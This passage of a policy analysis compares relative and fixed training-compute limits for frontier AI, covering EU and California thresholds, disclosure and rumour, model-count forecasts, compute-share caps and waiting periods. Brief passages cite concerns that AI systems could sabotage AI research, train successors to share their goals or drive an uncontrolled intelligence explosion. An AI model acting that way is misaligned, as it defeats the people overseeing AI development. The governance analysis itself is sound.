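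The estimate for Astra also suggests slower growth. If the record rose from 5e26 to between 9e26 and 1e27 in the fourteen months after Grok 4, it grew 1.7 to 1.8 times a year. Fivefold annual growth would have taken it to about 3.3e27. From Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 to Astra, the record grew a little under threefold a year. Epoch AI's fivefold trend describes the five largest models at each date since 2020, so the record can fall well below that trend for a year or two without disproving it. At the pace since Grok 4, a developer with k = 4 would take two to three years to match the record, instead of the ten months it would take at fivefold growth.

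Growth may resume soon. Transformer noted that companies were building data centers large enough for much bigger runs, and that the easy gains from reasoning were running out. Nesov guesses that a pre-training run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5e27 FLOP, well below the 6e27 he had expected for a 2027 frontier model. A run of that size would fit You's forecast, and the postponement suggests that voluntary delay is now a reason for the gap, along with the chip shortage.

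The public record stays the same whether training runs have plateaued or the leaders have kept scaling in secret, so a follower can't tell which has happened. A ceiling of 1.25e26 is what the rule intends if runs have plateaued, but it is several times too strict if the leaders have kept scaling.

### How secrecy and rumor affect the follower

Under a margin rule, a rival can keep the follower's limit from rising by not disclosing its larger runs, and the follower has no way to make it disclose them. The rival gives up little by doing this, since it already has commercial reasons for secrecy. It could also time its disclosures, publishing a large figure when it wants to impress investors and withholding one when it doesn't want to give a competitor more room.

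The follower has a motive to believe rumors. By late 2026 it could have cited forum posts that gave a specific figure for nearly every frontier model, worked out from chips, power and prices. The posts are careful, and Nesov corrected his when new evidence arrived, but a developer that had already begun a run of 3e26 FLOP based on the earlier figures could not have undone it. The follower could also choose among the estimates. Nesov writes that Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, compared with about twice as many for older chips. An unverified assumption about the number format could therefore change an estimate for a run on Rubin chips more than fourfold.

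Staff at competing labs may also hear privately about each other's runs. If the follower counts what they hear, its promise may track the real frontier more closely, but outsiders can't check whether the follower is keeping it. Relying only on a source named in advance avoids this problem but makes the delay longer whenever rivals are secretive.

A developer that won't accept an indefinite delay could write an assumed growth rate into the rule for periods without news. If it had assumed that the record doubled each year after Grok 4, it would have put the largest run at 1e27 by July 2026, close to the later estimate for Astra. But the assumed record would keep rising even if the real one didn't. With k = 4 and yearly doubling, the developer could train a model as large as Grok 4 after two years, even if nobody else had surpassed Grok 4.

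### Who could know more

Regulators can obtain figures that developers don't publish. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of the computational resources used in training, such as the number of FLOP, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 includes a standard form with an entry for training compute. The code encourages developers to consider making their documentation public, but neither the code nor the Act requires them to publish the compute figure.

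The AI Office could therefore learn the size of the largest run behind any model sold in Europe while followers still relied on estimates. The Office could help them by publishing the highest figure without naming the developer, though the field is small enough that people would probably guess which one it was. These duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so they may not cover models that a lab uses only internally.

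Outside auditors can see unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that labs report how they allocate their compute, and announces a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had already begun a separate review, for which Anthropic gave it sensitive internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the public version of the report. McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, and accepted that the redactions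 made METR's work harder to check. A follower would learn the size of a run from such an audit only if the lab agreed to disclose that figure.

Estimates of how many chips each lab uses are public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following figures for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
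| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The evidence behind these totals varies. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the OpenAI estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosure that it was using 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted to chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave nearly the same total, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI allowed for a larger error because the 1.4-gigawatt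 figure came from a competitor.

Even exact totals would only put an upper limit on a single run. If OpenAI had used half its chips for one run of 90 days at 40% utilization, it could have performed about 5.4e27 operations in 8-bit numbers, or 2.7e27 in 16-bit. The total leaves room for a run as large as the fivefold trend predicts. But a run of 1e26 FLOP, with the same length and utilization, would have taken only 1 to 3% of Anthropic's chips. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that the largest single site at the time could do that many runs in a month. The same amount of computing could instead go to one run of about 4e26 FLOP.

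How labs divide their chips narrows the range a little. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. This makes a run close to the upper limit unlikely. It also fits with xAI having the largest known run despite probably having the smallest fleet of the five. xAI may have concentrated its chips on a few big runs while its larger rivals spread theirs out, or it may have been more willing to talk about its compute.

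## Fixed compute thresholds compared with relative ones

A developer that promises to stay behind the largest known run has to find out how large its rivals' runs are. With a fixed threshold it needs to know only its own total, so secret runs and inflated claims cannot change its limit. The compute thresholds in existing AI laws are fixed, but they trigger duties for runs above them, whereas a ceiling would forbid those runs. A ceiling has to be set much more accurately than a trigger. A trigger that is too low makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but a ceiling that is too low stops harmless research, and one that is too high permits the models it was meant to prevent.

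### Figures in law and in Anthropic's proposal

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. This threshold is a proxy for capability, and a model below it can also qualify as having systemic risk if benchmarks show such capabilities, or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

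The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. According to *EU AI Act*, an online copy of the law, Article 97 grants this power for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews it automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects.

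California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 1e26 operations. The state's Department of Technology is to recommend updates each year, but only the legislature can change the number. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule issued in January 2025, used the same threshold to define "controlled models". In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

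In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for US federal law that returns to a threshold of 1e25 FLOP but adds a financial test. It covers only developers that train models above that threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would publish a risk report every six months, hire independent evaluators, and report serious incidents within 15 days. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposal, says the government should also be able to block dangerous deployments, but the compute threshold itself does not prohibit anything.

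The financial test excludes more companies than the compute threshold does. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4, $490 million for about 5e26 FLOP, implies that a 1e25 FLOP run at the same price per operation would cost about $10 million, which many startups could afford. The financial test also leaves a gap, because a company could spend about $100 million on a 1e26 FLOP run and stay under both financial limits. Anthropic says the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that adding a capability threshold may then make sense.

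### Kumar and Manning's forecast

A fixed compute threshold catches more models each year as training runs grow. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would be caught. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are highly cited or widely used, cost over $1 million to train, set a new state of the art, or clearly mattered historically. Of the more than 450 models with compute estimates, they fitted their forecast to the 296 from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because models are added to the database some months after release.

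They began with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1x a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4x, from a forecast based on chip production, chip efficiency and data-center spending, and 6.3x, the past growth rate of training compute in the database. They gave the 3.4x figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running finished models.

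The last step divides that training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, the compute spent on all models up to a given size rises almost in proportion to that size. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest therefore account for about 90% of the compute, and models between ten and a hundred times smaller account for about 9%. Kumar and Manning drew the largest single run's share at random from between 5% and 50%. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, filling each size band with models until its compute ran out.

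The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative number of models above each figure, with the 90% interval for the last year.

| Threshold | End of 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 1e26 FLOP | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 1e27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9 to 56) |

More models cross 1e25 each year than the year before, but the total grows by a smaller percentage each year. It almost doubles in 2025 and grows 1.4-fold in 2028. These forecasts are sensitive to the assumptions. The median forecast for the number of models above 1e25 in 2028 rises from 165 to 195 if both growth estimates get equal weight, and to 359 if smaller models get a much larger share of the compute. Kumar and Manning tested the larger share because the database omits many smaller models, which makes their main forecast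 more of a lower bound.

These are counts of models, and regulators could have to deal with more or fewer. The EU won't regulate models available only in China, and it may not treat video generators as general-purpose models. But companies that modify someone else's model could fall under the rules too. The rules might also discourage some companies from releasing large models.

Kumar and Manning's relative threshold would add reporting duties for any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A regulator would reset the threshold every three months, and a record set between resets would not change it until the next one, so developers would know the figure in advance. The median forecast for the number of models this rule would cover stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, and Kumar and Manning note that regulators might like this stability.

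### Why the relative count stays steady

The steadiness follows almost entirely from the assumptions, which reduce to a short formula that the paper doesn't give. Let L be the year's largest run, T the threshold, and s the share of the year's training compute that goes to the largest run. If developers spread compute across sizes in the proportions described above, the number of new models above T in a year is about

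ln(L / T) / s

A larger total amount of compute allows more training, but each model near the top is larger by the same factor, so the number of models doesn't change. When the threshold is a fixed fraction of the largest run, L / T is constant, and the count can change only if s does.

Kumar and Manning draw s for each year from 2025 to 2028 from the same distribution, whose middle value is about 16%. Putting 16% into the formula reproduces their results.

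| Distance below the largest run | Models a year from the formula | Median forecasts of Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| 1 order of magnitude | 15 | 14 to 16 |
| 1.5 orders of magnitude | 22 | 20 to 24 |

The paper's assumed spread for s also gives a 90% range of roughly 6 to 34 models for the middle row, close to the paper's intervals, which run from 6 to 35. Its forecast of a stable count therefore follows mostly from the assumption that the largest run's typical share of compute will not change.

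The formula also explains why more new models exceed a fixed threshold each year. If the threshold T stays at 1e25 while the largest run L grows 4.1x a year, ln(L / T) rises by the same amount every year, and the number of new models above the threshold rises by about nine. The paper's median estimates are 22 new models above 1e25 in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following three years.

In reality, the largest run's share of recorded training compute has varied widely. It was 46% in 2020 (GPT-3), 15% in 2022 (Google's Minerva) and about 37% in 2023 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra). For these years, the formula gives 5, 15 and 6 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, while the database shows 7, 16 and 11. The database count for 2021 was 19. The observed counts varied by a factor of nearly three within four years and were generally higher when compute was less concentrated.

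A regulator could plan around a count that varies between 7 and 19 far more easily than around one that keeps rising. But Kumar and Manning offer little evidence that the count will stay in that range. They tested their method on 2020 to 2023, years included in the data they had fitted it to, and the intervals were so wide (5 to 35 for 2023, for example) that few plausible results could have fallen outside them. In that test, they sampled the largest run's share uniformly between 5% and 50%, and the median count was 9 in three of the four years. For 2025 to 2028, they gave more weight to lower shares because they expected more developers to compete at the top. That judgment alone accounts for most of the rise in the median to 14 to 16.

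### Epoch AI's projection and the counts so far

A month later Epoch AI published a projection from the same database. It multiplies investment in the largest training cluster by hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run to get the size of the largest run each year. It then estimates how the year's other models are distributed below that run, based on the pattern since 2010. In the median scenario the largest run grows 4.6x a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Investment levels off in the conservative scenario, reaching $30 billion, and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

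| Models above 1e26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% interval | Epoch AI, median and range of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| Start of 2027 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Start of 2028 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| Start of 2029 | 81 (45 to 148) | no figure stated |
| Start of 2030 | beyond the forecast | 235 (61 to 528) |

Epoch AI's median projection reaches 80 models about a year earlier than Kumar and Manning's, partly because its largest runs grow faster and Kumar and Manning assume that the share of compute going to training falls in 2027. In both projections, a trigger of 1e26 would cover dozens of models within two or three years of the first one.

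The two estimates agree less about the number of models near the top. Epoch AI extrapolates 11% annual growth in the number of models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, reaching 11 models in 2030. That implies six or seven in 2025, about half of Kumar and Manning's figure. Epoch AI calls the historical trend weak. Its other scenarios for 2030 give 3 models if only one or two developers can keep up, and 56 if compute spreads widely. Its method takes the number near the frontier as an input, chosen separately from the rest, so its results cannot confirm that the number will be steady.

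Real counts depend on what is treated as a single model, which complicates comparisons. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the second is a further-trained version of the first, but a law might count them separately. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 1e25 through mid-2025, compared with about 34 implied by Kumar and Manning's medians for that date. Including the 22 uncertain models would bring the list to 55. Only two of the listed models, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, exceed 1e26.

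That is too early to test either forecast for 2026. The later evidence is scattered. Grok 4 passed 1e26 in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra probably did in September 2026. But Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 suggests that a leading developer can release many competitive models without adding to the number above 1e26.

### How a fixed ceiling ages

As more training runs cross a fixed threshold that triggers regulation, regulators have more work. If the threshold is instead a ceiling, developers who stay under it fall further behind the largest run as the record grows. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the record will be 25 times the ceiling two years after passing it. With Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x yearly growth, it would be 16 to 36 times the ceiling. The table shows how far the record has moved past the two legal thresholds. A developer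 that treated one of them as a ceiling would trail the record by at least this factor.

| Largest known run | Training compute | Multiple of 1e25 | Multiple of 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 46 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5e26 | 50 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (press estimate) | 9e26 | 90 | 9 |
| Fivefold yearly growth from Astra, September 2028 | 2.3e28 | 2,250 | 225 |

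In less than three years, the largest known training run has gone from five times a fixed ceiling of 1e25 FLOP to about ninety times. GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP, and few labs could have matched it in 2023. Epoch AI now estimates that a developer with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs of that size at once. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later.

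Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms improve by 1.8x to 5.3x a year. If every developer obeyed a ceiling of 1e26 and algorithms improved threefold a year, after two years a run at the ceiling would match a 9e26 run using late-2026 methods. This would take almost four years at the slowest estimated pace and about sixteen months at the fastest. Progress might slow under a ceiling, since researchers find new techniques partly by experimenting on large models. Still, a fixed compute ceiling delays a given capability and does not rule it out.

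LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations*, a legal summary from February 2025, lists three developments that undermine the EU's fixed compute threshold: greater efficiency, reinforcement learning, and distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. These are reasons to lower the threshold, because a smaller run can now produce a dangerous model. But the growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, and a regulator with a single number can't do both.

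### Whether the danger is relative or absolute

Fixed and relative limits suit different harms. A lab that wants to avoid spurring on its rivals has to consider what they have already built, and a fixed ceiling stays the same as rivals train larger models. In 2024 the largest known run was 5e25 FLOP, so a lab with a ceiling of 1e26 could have trained a model with twice as much compute as any other without breaking its promise. By late 2026 runs of 1e26 were so common that another would hardly have spurred on rivals, so the same ceiling was stricter than this purpose required. A relative margin adjusts as the largest known run grows.

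If the danger comes from the model itself, the size of rivals' runs does not change it. The risks in Anthropic's framework are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is no safer because another company has trained a model four times larger. A developer that keeps its runs to a quarter of the largest known one may match today's record run in about ten months. If it also benefits from threefold yearly gains in algorithms, it would match the record model's capability in about six.

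The usual argument for relative thresholds is that the second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. Anthropic's original safety policy rejected this reasoning because every company could use it. A better version is that defenders can use the first model to prepare for later ones. Anthropic says that its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. If companies fix those flaws before other developers have a comparable model, the delay reduces the harm that later models can do, and a given run size becomes less dangerous over time.

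How much the risk falls depends on how fast people can build defenses. Ten months may be enough to patch widely used software. Anthropic says in its framework that the most important investments in resilience, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, take years and cannot be set up by governments in a crisis. It acknowledges that resilience plans for loss of control are much less developed. A short delay may therefore do some good against cyberattacks and much less against biological weapons. For loss of control, its main use would be to let researchers study the leader's model first.

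A fixed threshold has a different problem, which is that nobody knows where to set it. Anthropic bases its financial and compute criteria on its current understanding of what dangerous models require, but by April 2025 developers had released about 30 models above 1e25, according to Kumar and Manning, and no known disaster had followed. A threshold of 1e25 is acceptable as a trigger for tests and reports, but as a ceiling it would have ruled out all of those models, including GPT-4. A relative margin doesn't need an estimate of where the danger begins, but it relies on the leader discovering the danger before the follower gets there, and on the leader telling people.

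A single developer would also find it harder to keep a fixed ceiling than a relative one. If a lab had promised in early 2023 never to exceed 1e25 FLOP, its training runs would now be about ninety times smaller than the largest. By Anthropic's argument for working on large models, much of that lab's safety research would no longer apply to frontier systems, and the lab would have little money or influence. A lab with a relative margin stays behind the frontier by roughly the same amount of time for as long as the frontier keeps growing. If every developer accepted the same fixed ceiling, it would not put anyone behind, and the leaders would have to compete on something other than the size of their training runs.

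Outsiders can check a fixed limit more easily than a relative one because they need to estimate only one run. Suppose benchmark scores suggest that a developer has used half the compute it is allowed. Given the error figures for the benchmark method and the same lognormal assumption as before, the chance that it has broken a fixed limit is about 20 to 24%. If the limit is relative and outsiders also have to estimate the record from benchmark scores, the chance rises to between 27 and 31%.

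### The lower of two limits

A developer worried about both harms could follow whichever limit is lower. With a margin of k and a fixed ceiling F, its largest run would be

C ≤ min(L / k, F)

If k = 4, F = 1e27 and the record is 5e26, the relative limit applies first, at 1.25e26. If the record grows fivefold a year, it will reach 4e27 after 15 or 16 months, and the fixed ceiling will apply from then on. The developer therefore trails the frontier while the frontier is at sizes the developer considers tolerable, and stops scaling up at the size where it thinks the danger begins.

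The fixed part also limits the damage from a false claim. When xAI announced Grok 3, the ceiling for a developer with k = 10 jumped from 5.0e24 to 4.6e25. A backstop of 2e25 would have stopped the rise there and given the developer time to decide how far to believe the announcement. The weakness is that F will seem more and more restrictive once it applies, and a developer that raises it whenever it becomes inconvenient is left with only the relative rule.

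If the developer instead took the higher of the two limits, it could always train up to the fixed one, even if rivals kept their runs secret and the relative limit were still an outdated record divided by k. The fixed limit has to be well below the largest known run, or the developer could set the record itself.

Regulators could use the same construction for a trigger, and they have more reason to take the higher figure. Kumar and Manning say governments can either expand their capacity, with lighter duties for less risky models, or narrow the scope. A trigger at 1e25 or a tenth of the largest run, whichever is higher, would narrow it automatically. Grok 4 is the largest known run, which puts the trigger at 5e25. Only six of the 25 models with compute estimates on Epoch AI's list reach that figure, two of them exactly. The other 19, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would no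 longer meet the threshold, although they are no less capable than when regulators first worried about them. The EU's power to designate individual models would matter much more under such a rule.

### A dated schedule

A developer or a treaty could instead set the permitted size for each year in advance, for example 1.25e26 in the first year, doubling each year after. Nobody would need to know the record. Developers could also plan around the schedule, which matters when a data center takes one to two years to build, and the schedule could reflect how long safety work is expected to take.

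If a developer's compute limit follows a fixed schedule, its gap to the record depends on how accurate the forecast behind the schedule was. Suppose the record starts at 5e26 and the limit starts at a quarter of that and doubles every year. If the record grows fivefold a year, the limit falls to 1/25 of the record after two years. If the record doesn't grow, the limit reaches it after two years. This second case is a serious possibility, since the largest known runs grew less than twofold in the fourteen months after Grok 4. To guard against it, the developer could add a relative margin to the schedule and follow whichever gives the lower limit. It would then need to know the record only when the record was growing slowly, but that is also when an undisclosed run would be most likely to mislead it.

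### Revision by a named body

The other way to keep a figure current is to let an institution change it. The EU has had this arrangement since August 2024, and the results so far are discouraging. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states that September on its plans for the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for companies to rebut the presumption.

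In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although it expected to begin enforcing the rules in August and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The official text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 1e25. The largest known run was five times the threshold when the Commission got the power to change it, and fifty times the threshold two years later.

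Besides slowness, one reason for the delay is that companies want legal predictability, and frequent changes to the figure make it harder for them to know which rules will apply to a model they are still planning. The Commission also has to decide whether to raise the figure because of the number of models or lower it because algorithms have improved. The governments that pressed for a change had a commercial interest in raising it.

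Annual review, as in Anthropic's proposal, would be faster but would still lag behind the growth of training runs. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the record would be a fiftieth of it a year later. Quarterly updates, as Kumar and Manning describe, would limit the drift to about 1.5-fold, but no regulator could hold a full consultation every three months. The law could make the quarterly update automatic by specifying the formula and the source for the size of the largest known run, leaving the regulator to decide only whether a particular class of models needs a lower threshold. If the threshold is a ceiling on training compute, the law would also need an absolute limit that automatic updates could not exceed, because otherwise each new record would raise the permitted size for everyone.

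## Limits that do not refer to the largest run

A relative threshold that updates automatically still needs a figure for the largest run. In the second half of 2026, researchers and the heads of two leading AI companies proposed limits that do not need this figure. They would restrict how a developer divides its own chips, how soon it may use a new model for research, or how capable its models may become.

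Supporters of these limits all talk about "pacing" AI, but they mean different things by it. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing by when developers reach a specified level of capability. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. A lab that finished its safety work early and trained the world's largest model on its original schedule might satisfy that description without delaying anything.

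### Shares of a developer's own compute

AI Futures Project suggested that the US government could require AI companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on running finished models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. That would leave 5% for capabilities research, which makes models more capable and includes training new ones. Requiring companies to spend 100% on outside customers would amount to a pause. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so a company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share. If it used that share to improve its models, it would pay the full cost and its competitors would benefit too. But strict publication rules could make the safety research less relevant, because companies would keep their best algorithms out of it. The group therefore proposed starting with a safety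 share of 5% and raising it once the arrangement worked.

On 18 November two members of the group proposed capping capabilities research itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) set the cap at 15% of a company's compute. The company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the shares, which an independent auditor would verify. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company before any cap, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, serving customers 19%, other research 4%, and classifiers that detect misuse 4%, while 7% sits idle. They count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety, but admit that they can't define the category precisely.

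Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that humans can no longer control its progress. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. The estimate is rough. Larsen and Dean favor a slowdown, published quickly, and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

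A developer can follow a share rule without knowing anything about its rivals. The rule also avoids arguments about which stages of training to count, because experiments, pre-training and later training all fall under the same cap. However, outsiders would have to rely on the auditor to check compliance. Public estimates of how many chips each lab uses don't show how the lab divides them, and a model's benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much compute its developer used for experiments.

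A share rule limits a developer's capabilities research to a share s of its own total compute T, which keeps growing. The limit is s × T, so it grows as fast as T. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the total grows by a factor h each year, research compute returns to its old level after ln 4.3 / ln h years. The formula is the same as for the delay under a relative margin, except that the developer trails where it would have been without the cap instead of trailing a rival.

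| Yearly growth in the company's total compute | Time until research compute is back at its old level |
|---|---|
| 2.5x | 19 months |
| 3.3x | 15 months |
| 4.1x (OpenAI's growth from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025) | 12 months |

A theoretical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that progress would then resume at its former rate from a lower starting point. In the model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete therefore grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute, so if compute growth halves, progress halves too. A constant share cap lowers the amount of research compute once but does not change its growth rate. The paper acknowledges that the model's assumption is contestable, because it rules out runaway progress driven by software alone.

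A cap could matter more if AI systems were already doing most of the research. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, estimates that a company with a tenth of the research compute would go through takeoff about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the effect scales smoothly, a 4.3-fold cut in compute would make takeoff about three times slower.

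The same share also allows different companies very different amounts of research. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of the chips they had at the end of 2025, a 15% cap would have allowed OpenAI the equivalent of about 260,000 H100s for capabilities research and SpaceXAI about 93,000. If OpenAI had put its whole allowance into one 90-day run at 40% utilization, it could have reached about 8e26 16-bit FLOP, well above the 5e26 estimated for Grok 4. This is unlikely, since it would have left no compute for experiments, but it means a developer could keep to the cap and still set a compute record. A developer could also raise its allowance by buying more chips, as long as it found other uses for most of them.

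An absolute cap would close this gap. A June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, combines a hard cap on a company's total research compute with a progressive tax below the cap and a separate limit on individual training runs. The caps are for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse, and the tax is for harms that grow more gradually. A company could not raise these limits by buying more chips. But someone would have to choose and revise the numbers, as with the fixed FLOP thresholds in existing laws.

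AI Futures Project itself pointed out that constant shares add most of their extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time late in an intelligence explosion, when the risk of moving too fast is higher and more capable AI systems could help with safety research.

### Waiting before a new model does AI research

The group's alternative was to let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The group recommended that governments choose this rule or the compute shares, but not both. This rule depends on a cutoff date that moves forward one day every day, and a developer needs only its own records to know which of its models qualify.

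If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a model at the nine-month limit would have used about 3.3 times less compute than the newest one. At the much slower pace since Grok 4, the gap would be only about 1.5-fold. The wait would still be nine months if growth stopped, unlike the delay under a relative margin. A developer that wants time to study each model before using it to build the next would find a fixed wait more useful than a margin.

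A waiting period doesn't limit the size of a training run. A company could train the largest model in the world and sell it immediately, as long as its own researchers kept using older models. The public would then have each model before the company could use it to speed up its research, which AI Futures Project considers an advantage because society would have more time to respond. The group also thinks the rule would delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage AI research or train their successors to share their goals. The rule would slow progress most if AI research were accelerating sharply, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect to give up little by accepting it.

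On 30 November, Amodei adopted a shorter version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called for "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without human involvement or understanding. According to the details quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on models that raise the state of the art. During those two weeks, it may still use a model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

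Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of both waiting periods. The table shows his median delays and how much the largest run would grow over each period if it grew fivefold a year.

| Waiting period | Growth in the largest run | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
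| 14 days | 1.06x | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 1.3x to 1.5x | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians of wide distributions. For the longer period, Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model, which he called generous. In his estimates, the final delay is longer than the waiting period, presumably because each generation of models starts late and the delays add up.

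To enforce a waiting period, an auditor has to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. Exemptions for safety work make this harder, since the auditor must also separate safety research from capabilities research. Anthropic draws that line itself for its 14-day trial, which the technology blog Tech Trenches objects to in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Evaluators working inside the company could check this, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. But Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have so far given less access than that, partly to protect their intellectual property.

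### Limits on perplexity

A third group of proposals would limit how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose it gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2 twice and 1/4 twice. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.69 and −1.39. Averaging the four logarithms and dropping the minus sign gives 1.04, which is the model's log-perplexity on that text. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.8, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the pre-training loss in the scaling laws.

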